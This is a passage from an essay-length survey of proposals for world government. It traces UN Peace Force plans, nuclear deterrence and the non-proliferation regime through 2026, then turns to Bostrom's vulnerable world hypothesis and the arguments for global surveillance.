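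The treaty might prevent this by ordering the Force to attack any country found with a nuclear weapon, without waiting for a vote. Governments would take that threat more seriously, but a mistake by inspectors could start a nuclear war. Anyone who controlled the inspectors could also invent a violation and have the UN destroy an innocent country.

### Strong enough to stop a great power, and strong enough to rule it

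A force strong enough to disarm the Soviet Union or the United States against its will could also make it do almost anything else. The Soviet government and the Cincinnati Enquirer both saw this. In 1961 the Soviet Union argued that nothing would guarantee that an international army would serve peace rather than the expansion of "some State or group of States". It pointed to the Congo, where it blamed UN troops for the overthrow and murder of the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. The Enquirer found it easy to imagine the Peace Force going into action against the United States.

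An international force can enforce the law if it is stronger than any one state, and the states can still resist it if their combined armies are stronger than the force. For example, if ten states each have an army of 10 units, a UN army of 20 could defeat any one of them but not all ten together. Complete disarmament removes the states' ability to resist, because when their armies fall to almost nothing, even a small UN army is stronger than all of them combined.

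If states kept some weapons as a check on the UN force, they could still fight one another, and their trained soldiers and arms factories would let them rearm quickly. A state with 20 nuclear bombs may also be able to deter a UN force with 100. The planners of 1958 to 1963 mostly accepted complete disarmament and tried to make the UN force safe by other means.

National quotas would make it hard for one country to take control of the force from within. With Clark and Sohn's 3% limit, no country could supply more than 15,000 of Bloomfield's 500,000 soldiers, and the twelve most populous countries together could supply at most 36%. But the quotas would also make soldiers less likely to refuse to fire on a crowd, because at least 97% of the troops the UN sent into any country would be foreigners. The UN could therefore rely on them more, both against a government that was secretly rearming and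 against people demonstrating for their freedom.

Soldiers from so many countries might also not be loyal to the UN. Henry Dicks, another contributor to Bloomfield's symposium, hoped for soldiers inspired by zeal for peace, and suggested the Gurkhas and the French Foreign Legion as possible models. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* points out that the Legion had always suffered from desertions, even though it served the French state under mostly French officers. In 1961 the French government disbanded paratroop battalions in the Legion because it feared mutiny. If soldiers had no loyalty to a country and little to the UN, they might become loyal to their commander instead, as the legions of the late Roman republic did.

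The usual safeguard against an ambitious general is to divide the command. Schelling joked that a suspicious political authority might appoint generals to rule on alternate days, as Rome did during Hannibal's invasion. Sohn's committee of seven would be more practical, but much would depend on its voting rule. If four votes were enough to launch an attack, a conspirator would need to win over four members, whereas if the vote had to be unanimous, a government that wanted to rearm could block an attack by winning over only one. Under either rule, the committee would control the missiles only as long as the crews who could fire them obeyed it.

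Dispersed bases would make a coup harder, since no single garrison could seize the whole arsenal, but they would help less if the commanders at headquarters rebelled. In the 1930s Noel-Baker had proposed limiting the danger by giving an international air force fighters and no bombers. The nearest equivalent was Clark and Sohn's plan to lock up the UN's nuclear weapons under a separate authority. Rebels would then have to capture the storage sites first, though the need for permission would also delay an honest commander in an emergency. Shrinking the arsenal would be a weaker safeguard, because even 20 missiles could terrorise countries that had none. The UN would therefore be dangerous long before it was strong enough to defeat a rearmed great power.

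Each of these safeguards would have made some kind of misuse harder, and quotas and locked storage look worth having in any such force. But none would have let the members defeat the UN if its civilian and military leaders acted together. Deudney's alternative, in which states restrain one another's weapons directly, avoids this problem by having no central force.

*International Force* (Bloomfield, 1963) also included articles by two political scientists who specialised in power politics. Hans Morgenthau wrote about the political conditions for an international police force. Those conditions are demanding, since a UN force would have to act against a whole country, whose police, workers and newspapers might all support their government. Stanley Hoffmann called his critical article *Erewhon or Lilliput?*, after Samuel Butler's imaginary country and Jonathan Swift's island of tiny people who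 tie down a giant. The title suits the two ways these plans could fail, since the force might need political conditions that exist only in fiction, or it might be too weak to restrain a great power.

No government seriously tried to create the force. Kennedy's officials privately decided to "leave the question open", and Canada complained that this made the West look as if it wanted to keep the nuclear threat for ever. American newspapers attacked the whole plan as a path to world government. The administration faced opposition at home and in Moscow, and let the idea fade.

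Bloomfield thought that if the communist countries changed peacefully, a limited world government was at least 25 years away, and more likely 50. But he thought it could come at any time if the superpowers frightened themselves badly enough through "a series of sudden, nasty, and traumatic shocks". Seven months after he finished his study, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. In 1963 they agreed on a direct telegraph line between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but both kept their armies and went on building missiles.

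## Nuclear deterrence and the non-proliferation regime

After the Cuban missile crisis, each superpower kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and both tried to stop more countries from getting the bomb. These policies fell far short of creating a common army. Craig argues that mutual deterrence suited their leaders because it reduced the danger of war without forcing them to build a world state together or choose between surrender and a war of conquest.

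### Forces that survive a surprise attack

A second-strike force is one that can still retaliate after an enemy has attacked it. Submarines qualify because an attacker cannot find them, whereas a surprise attack might destroy all the bombers parked on a few airfields. The United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet Union built a comparable fleet later in the decade.

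Suppose a hypothetical country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and four submarines at sea with 80 warheads each. A surprise attack destroys 95% of the land-based missiles and, with extraordinary luck, three of the submarines. The country still has 100 warheads, the most Bloomfield thought the UN would need to police a disarmed world. Even after such a successful attack, the attacker could still lose all its large cities.

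Burnham and Russell had in mind a world government imposed by one dominant state, which they assumed could win a war and survive it. Nuclear deterrence closed this route. A decisive strategic advantage would now require a way to destroy or intercept nearly every enemy warhead at once. Craig describes a group of strategists who think the United States could get close to this with accurate weapons, better intelligence and missile defence. AI might one day help with this. Craig considers such "nuclear primacy" the most logical way to reach an American-led world order, but also tremendously dangerous.

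Deterrence also weakens the case for a world government by agreement. If a state can protect its people by threatening to retaliate, it has less reason to give up its weapons. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz took this argument furthest. According to Craig, Waltz thought nuclear deterrence was essentially the perfect defence, because the consequences of a war would be so obvious that nobody would start one. A common authority would then be unnecessary. Waltz also criticised efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since he expected a world full of nuclear-armed states to be peaceful.

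The record since 1945 only partly supports him. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the great powers have not fought another world war. But Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had the bomb, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999 and attacked each other with missiles and aircraft in 2025. Fear of retaliation also does not protect against false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess that the report was wrong.

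The period is also too short to show that deterrence is safe. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. The table shows the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war, for different yearly risks.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.2% | 86% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

Given the 77-year record, a yearly risk of 5% looks very unlikely, but the record is hardly enough to distinguish 1% from 0.2%. The illustrative calculation about joining a world government gives different results at those two figures. Waltz and the supporters of a world state can therefore disagree without either misreading the evidence.

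### The unequal bargain

Governments with nuclear weapons were less enthusiastic than Waltz about spreading them. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, lets members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their nuclear industries. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for disarming.

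Most of the world accepted these terms partly because a country without the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build one either. Many members also had a nuclear-armed ally. Countries without the bomb were giving up a weapon they did not yet have, which is much easier than handing over an existing arsenal.

Governments run their own nuclear plants and report how much nuclear material they have to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They try to notice quickly if a government diverts about 25 kilograms of the explosive form of uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough for a first bomb. Oppenheimer and the other American consultants had rejected a similar system as too weak in 1946. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its obligations,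 it can report the matter to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. The IAEA is an international authority with no force of its own, and the states best able to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty are exempt from its main prohibition, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, as are alliances and the expense of a bomb programme. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A world government could not allow its members to leave in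 this way and build bombs.

Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closer to a world law than a treaty does, in that it binds every UN member, including India, Pakistan and Israel, and not only the states that sign it. The Council adopted it in 2004, after the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling equipment for making bomb material to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It requires governments to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A committee of the Council reviews what governments report about their own laws, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a government that does nothing.

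### Enforcement in Iraq and Iran

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Inspectors then discovered a large secret effort to build a nuclear bomb. The IAEA had missed it because its inspectors normally visited only the sites and materials that governments declared, although some of the secret work took place at a research centre they visited regularly. The inspectors, who now had much wider powers and were dealing with a defeated government, dismantled the programme within a few years. The agency later offered all countries an agreement giving it broader access, but signing is voluntary.

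The inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in late 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Within two weeks the United States and Britain invaded without a new resolution authorising force, and they found no such programme afterwards. Inspection had worked better than its critics believed, but the two governments that overrode the inspectors could also have vetoed any Council attempt to restrain them.

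Iran, the current case, is a member of the NPT and denies wanting a bomb, but it enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. A larger war began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. According to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, the International Atomic Energy Agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, or more than ten times the amount whose diversion inspectors aim to detect. Iran would have to enrich it further for an ordinary bomb, but that would take less work than the enrichment already done. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

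The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency said in November it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Iran replied that the United States sits on the agency's board and would learn whatever the inspectors learned. Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) quotes an Iranian statement that there was no "solid guarantee" that this information "would not be used for further attacks".

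Soviet leaders had feared the same thing in 1946 and again in 1961. Iran may be using the danger as an excuse, but the danger is real, since its enemies have already bombed sites that the agency was inspecting. Attacks can destroy buildings but leave the rest of the world knowing less about where the uranium is. They may also persuade other governments that they need a bomb, since the United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked North Korea, which has them.

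### Arms limits and the treaty in late 2026

Members of the NPT meet to review it about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, and the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called it "disastrous for this regime". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on new limits, and any expression of concern about North Korea, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, since its obligations do not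 depend on these documents. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that the conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes.

Limits on the largest arsenals have fared worse. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. It expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But an October article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Садитесь, тройка!*, found that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries had no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the old limits for a while, but the American government was not interested, because China is enlarging its arsenal and any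 new agreement would have to include it.

China has consistently refused, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it and announced no negotiations on cutting arsenals. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The three governments accepted no binding limit on themselves, although they could impose almost any rule on the rest of the world if they agreed on it.

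### The struggle for recognition

Some scholars of international relations expect a world government, although none of this looks much like progress towards one. Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, and guessed that it would take about 200 years. Part of his argument is the familiar one about weapons. The rest, which Jebari and Adler summarise, is about the desire of people and nations to be recognised as equals with rights.

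1. People want recognition so much that they will sometimes sacrifice their security for it.
2. Unequal recognition does not last. The people at the bottom fight against it, suppressing them is expensive, and the people at the top get little satisfaction from the respect of those they despise.
3. States therefore come to recognise one another, and their wars become more limited.
4. A few rogue states remain dangerous, so the others join together for protection.
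5. Any state can still withdraw its recognition. Only an authority that can stop states from opting out can turn recognition into a secure right, and that authority is a world state.

The early steps fit the period since 1945 fairly well. The UN had 51 members at its founding and has 193 now, mostly because colonies won their independence. In 1991 a coalition authorized by the Security Council drove Iraq out of Kuwait. India refused to join the NPT partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and Indian leaders defended their 1998 nuclear tests in similar terms. Wendt would expect roughly this from a proud country in the lower class of an unequal system.

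The last step has much less support. Most peoples who won recognition wanted a state of their own, and many have guarded its sovereignty jealously. The five permanent members of the Security Council have also kept their superior status for eighty years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not refute Wendt, because he allows for setbacks, but that allowance and a time frame that runs to about 2200 make his theory very hard to test. His second step also assumes that suppressing people remains difficult. If surveillance or automated police made it easy, a world state could deny recognition to much of humanity and still survive, which would remove his main reason for expecting a just one.

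### Restraint without a monopoly of force

Deudney agrees with Wendt that nuclear weapons and anarchy are incompatible, but he considers a central world state too dangerous and unnecessary. Since a government of the whole planet would have no foreign enemies, he thinks its members could design it from the start without the means of repression.

Deudney's alternative to a monopoly of force is for states to reduce their nuclear weapons, make them slower to use, keep their parts separate, and require several independent authorities to consent to every important decision. A country could, for example, store its warheads hundreds of miles from its missiles, behind locks that need a second key held by foreign inspectors. It could rearm within weeks if the system broke down, so its enemies would still hesitate to attack it, but it could not launch a surprise attack.

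Parts of this have happened. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, and American and Russian officers spent years counting each other's missiles. Deudney's claim that nuclear weapons block conquest holds for the states that have them, none of which has been conquered, but not for their neighbours. Russia could invade Ukraine partly because its arsenal discouraged other countries from sending troops. The end of New START shows how easily governments can abandon mutual restraint when one of them loses interest.

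Craig doubts that such restraint could go far enough. Even a few missiles would be decisive in a disarmed world, and they are easy to hide. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. A body able to give a better guarantee would have to search every country and overpower any that resisted, so it would in effect be a state. Craig adds that only the United States could lead the liberal order that Deudney hopes for, and that Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did. An order without them would have to stay armed against them, as is basically the case today.

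This is a strong objection to complete disarmament under a weak authority. The objection has less force against a modest version of Deudney's scheme, in which each state keeps a small arsenal that would survive an attack. If a country has 200 protected warheads, a rival gains little by hiding ten. This arrangement would leave some danger of war, but much less than the arsenals of the 1980s did.

Craig's objection to Deudney also applies to his own proposal, that the great powers must compromise on a world state that none of them dominates. A government that distrusts a weak international body because rivals might control it has even more reason to distrust a strong one. Craig grants that fear of an inescapable tyranny is justified, but does not say how to prevent one. He says it is better to look for ways to do so than to rely on a half-measure that cannot work.

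### How likely a common system is

Without choosing between these theories, Jebari and Adler predict that the world will probably come under some "world system of governance". They mean institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with accepted authority and help states cooperate. Such a system could be Wendt's world state, Deudney's system of mutual restraint, or a close union of democracies like the European Union. Only the first would clearly be a world government in the sense used here, so their prediction is easier to satisfy than Wendt's.

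Jebari and Adler treat the agreement among rival theories as a reason for confidence, but how much confidence it adds depends on how the theories are related. Suppose, for illustration, that three theories each have a 25% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 58% (1 − 0.75³) if they are independent, and 75% if no two can be right together. If they share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, it is 25%. Wendt and Deudney disagree about the outcome, since Wendt thinks anything short of a world state is unstable, but they may share an assumption, such as that humanity will avoid a disastrous war for long enough. Jebari and Adler also reviewed mainly theories that predict a common system, and a survey of theories that predict continued rivalry would produce a very different number.

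They base the timing partly on trends. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and new institutions appeared, including the International Criminal Court in 2002. But institutions can multiply for fifty years without gaining any power over the strongest states. The criminal court has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023, and in the same declaration in which he, Trump and Xi promised a nuclear dialogue, they also promised to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts.

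The realist John Mearsheimer objects to all such predictions on two grounds. First, he argues that oceans stop any state from dominating the whole world. Jebari and Adler answer that satellites, long-range drones and nuclear-powered fleets have made distance less important. They are probably right, but the main obstacle to ruling Russia or China today is those countries' ability to retaliate, which better fleets do not remove. Second, Mearsheimer argues that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and do not change them. Jebari and Adler leave it to liberals to answer this objection, although the events of 2026 make it the more troubling of the two.

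### Secession from a nuclear-armed state

A world state would by definition end war between states, but civil wars could still break out within it, and these can be just as deadly. The American Civil War killed more American soldiers than any of the country's foreign wars, and most wars since 1945 have been fought mainly within states. Waltz warned that if states expected a world government, they might prepare for a civil war over who would control it.

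The danger would continue after such a government was founded. If a large region wanted to leave while some of the world state's missiles were on its territory, and the soldiers there sided with the region, the world would again have two nuclear powers, and they would already be fighting. A constitution could give regions a legal right to secede, but a region that left could build bombs. The government would therefore have to keep its power over weapons there, leaving the region independent in everything except defence.

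The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the closest real example to the breakup of a nuclear-armed world state, and it went better than this argument implies. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and Ukraine alone had nearly 2,000 strategic warheads. No nuclear war followed, and all three had handed the weapons to Russia by the end of 1996. But Moscow did not fight to keep the three republics in the union, and it had kept control of the launch codes. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then invaded in 2014 and 2022. A region thinking of leaving a world state might conclude that it should keep any warheads it had.

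Secession is a more serious problem for Craig's world state than for Deudney's system, whose parts keep some means of defence and may have less reason to leave. But the risk of secession does not show that a world state would be more dangerous than anarchy, because a civil war that starts with one nuclear arsenal may be less likely to destroy humanity than a war between three nuclear-armed states.

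### Nuclear weapons and power inside the state

Nuclear weapons may have concentrated power within countries, though they failed to do so among them. Missiles arrive too quickly for a legislature to debate a response. Governments keep targets, codes and many of the dangers secret. A nuclear attack needs only a few trained crews, whereas a leader who wants a conventional war has to recruit, tax and persuade much of the population. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Officers check that the order is genuine, but nobody has the right to veto it. The scholar Elaine Scarry called this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argued that it violates the constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war.

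The political scientist Robert Dahl worried in the 1980s that democracies had in effect handed nuclear policy to a small group of guardians. He denied that experts deserved this authority. Whether to kill the people of a city because their government has attacked is a moral question, on which a physicist or a general has no special competence.

Much of the concentration is also a choice. A country whose submarines will survive an attack does not need to answer within minutes, so it could require several officials to agree on retaliation. There is even more time to decide on a first strike, and members of the US Congress have proposed, so far without success, requiring a declaration of war before one. Governments also differ in how much they keep secret. The American government has at times published the size of its stockpile, while President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France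 would stop doing so, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Voters can influence budgets, treaties and where weapons are based, and New Zealand banned nuclear-armed ships from its ports in the 1980s.

Such influence has not led the nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons. Seventy-five countries have joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Around the time of the conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans and France expanded compensation for people harmed by its tests, decades after the explosions.

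Nuclear weapons can keep foreign armies out, but they have not made rulers safe from their own people, because rulers still need forces willing to arrest protesters or fire on them. The Soviet government had tens of thousands of warheads when it fell. The officials who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from the nuclear command system, but they gave up within three days because too few soldiers would act against the crowds.

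## Weapons that individuals could make, and the argument for global surveillance

Bloomfield had assumed that nobody would invent a weapon that let a few people terrorise the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if somebody did. Deterrence would not help much, because a government cannot usefully threaten someone who is willing to die or someone it cannot identify.

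In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking, annoyed that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, had called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In a scenario he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

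Szilard could not have kept such a discovery secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish related work, he would have had to tell them why, and each of them could have told others. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. After the first few cities burned, governments might have confiscated all the glass and batteries they could find, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's "optimistic" version, survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the police may execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

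### The hypothesis and the types of vulnerability

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, such as nuclear weapons. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

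The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their people closely enough to make it nearly impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

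Anarchy between states is only the second feature. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder, so a world government that left policing as it is now would still be vulnerable to easy nukes.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who would cause the devastation and why.

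| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm for ordinary gain | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
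| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who believe the technology is safe | More caution, if everyone with the technology shares it |

A technology can create a type 1 vulnerability by being very easy to use or very destructive. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably last only a few years if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions after a single release. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

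In "safe first strike", by contrast, only states have the weapon. Suppose missile submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever country attacked first would survive fairly well and the other would not, so even a peaceful government would be afraid to wait. The Cold War may have come closer to this than strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said his side knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were for a time.

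### Why some dangers need both remedies

Preventive policing means stopping people before they act, which requires watching them while they prepare. It would do little about a safe first strike, because the governments that controlled the police would also control the missiles. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make this danger worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. Preventing a safe first strike would require a body that can order all states to disarm and verify that they have, perhaps with a nuclear arsenal of its own. Preventing much worse global warming would also require an authority over states, but not constant surveillance, since emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

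Preventing an easily made plague would require both remedies. Every country would have to watch its own people, because a single release in any of them could kill billions worldwide. Bostrom thinks that if one state refused, even because its constitution protected privacy, the others would have grounds to treat it like a failed state that shelters terrorists. Some authority would then have to make it comply. As the term is used here, that authority would be a world government even if it did nothing else.

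The police would also have to stop almost every attacker. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy one city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. If each attacker could kill everyone on Earth, the police would need a chance of missing any one attacker below about 1 in 76,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

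### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how such a system could be used.

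He suggests that if the price fell to about $140 per person each year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP. In 2019, covering about 7.7 billion people at that price would have cost nearly $1.1 trillion, or about 1.2% of a world GDP of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls to about 0.8% if GDP is measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and gives a total of more than $130 trillion. Market rates are the better measure for cameras and computers, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers. The world economy has since grown enough that $140 a person would come to slightly under 1% even at market rates.

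The system would also be harder for poor countries to afford than a global average suggests. In a country that produces $700 per person each year, $140 is a fifth of its output, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the surveillance of poorer ones. They would then probably want to run it too. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but that depends on whether it works as intended.

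### Public support after attacks, and the danger of waiting

People might drift into total surveillance because each step is convenient, or they might demand it after a disaster. Bostrom thinks that in the easy-nukes scenario, once a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support both total surveillance, as an urgent necessity, and locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

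The actual ratio may be far worse. With 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, detaining only 100 innocent people per plotter, or 800,000 in all, would require a test that wrongly picked out just one person in 10,000. A test that caught every plotter but was wrong about 1% of everyone else would pick out 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 per plotter. A frightened public might still accept this at first, particularly if most of those detained belonged to unpopular groups.

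Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be too late if governments waited for attacks to create the necessary support. Reliable worldwide surveillance would take many years to build, but a scientific paper and a careless blog post might give the public a weapon within days. Agreements between states often take decades, and one government may change its mind while another is still deciding. Even though both superpowers accepted that the danger of nuclear war was real, they disarmed only to a limited extent. Some dangers might also give no convincing warning, or the people who understood them might be unable to explain them without revealing how to make the weapon.

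One attraction of a single dominant power is that it could act quickly. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He says this capacity need not work by fully legitimate means. The route by dominance would still face the obstacles it has faced since the 1940s, because a superpower that cannot disarm Russia or China without risking its own cities also cannot force them to put cameras on their citizens.

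Most states might not need a global authority to make them adopt surveillance. A weapon that any citizen could make would threaten every government, and most would want to police their own people whatever other states did. The authority would be needed mainly for states that could not afford the surveillance system or objected to it. Great powers acting together could coerce a weak state, but a powerful democracy that refused on principle would be much harder to coerce, and the superpower Bostrom imagines might itself be that democracy.

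### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether these powers would be desirable overall. The reason supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization, not surveillance for other purposes.

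A camera that can see someone building a bomb can also see someone printing a leaflet, so the equipment can't be relied on to maintain that distinction. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the system in advance but leave it mostly switched off until an emergency. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because anyone who later took power would only have to switch it on. He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the authorities activated only with a warrant. Even if the authorities obeyed the rules for years, the cameras would still be there for a worse government to use.

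Bostrom proposes structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to consent before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible. In another version, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it needs investigation. He thinks such a system could be highly effective and still "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

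The first part of this safeguard depends on the parties staying independent. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing to an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.03%. If the same ruler appoints all five, it could be close to 20%. Under a world government, no rival state could appoint some of the keyholders, and encryption could not protect them from arrest. The keyholders must also act quickly in a real emergency. If each has a 95% chance of responding in time, all five will do so only 77% of the time. Requiring only three of the five would make a timely response more likely, but it would also make abuse easier.

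Limiting what officials can see is more promising, because it would make routine snooping harder even if the keyholders were weak. But somebody would still have to decide what the software should flag as suspicious. The public could not easily check those criteria, because if they were published, attackers might learn from them how to make the weapon. Structured transparency therefore looks much more useful against a corrupt official than against a government that has decided to change the purpose of the system.

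Bostrom also argues for building early because a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one begun in panic, and so lower the total risk of tyranny. That is possible, but the careful project would also train the staff and install the cameras that a panicking government would need.

### Huemer's extrapolation and Hanson's missing trend

The American philosopher Michael Huemer reluctantly reached a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He is a libertarian, and he finds this argument against his own position hard to answer. He notes that as technologies advance, they generally do more, cost less and remain open to misuse. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Somebody among 8 billion people will want to, so he expects humanity to die out the day after such a technology appears.

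Huemer is concerned with extinction, and he counts even a small chance of it as an enormous loss. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with 8 billion people living 80 years each, the future holds 100 trillion lives, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million of them. He doubts that governments could prevent extinction by restricting only the most dangerous technologies, because they might not recognise them all in advance. The remaining option he sees is to monitor everyone closely, especially government officials, though he ends by asking readers for a better idea.

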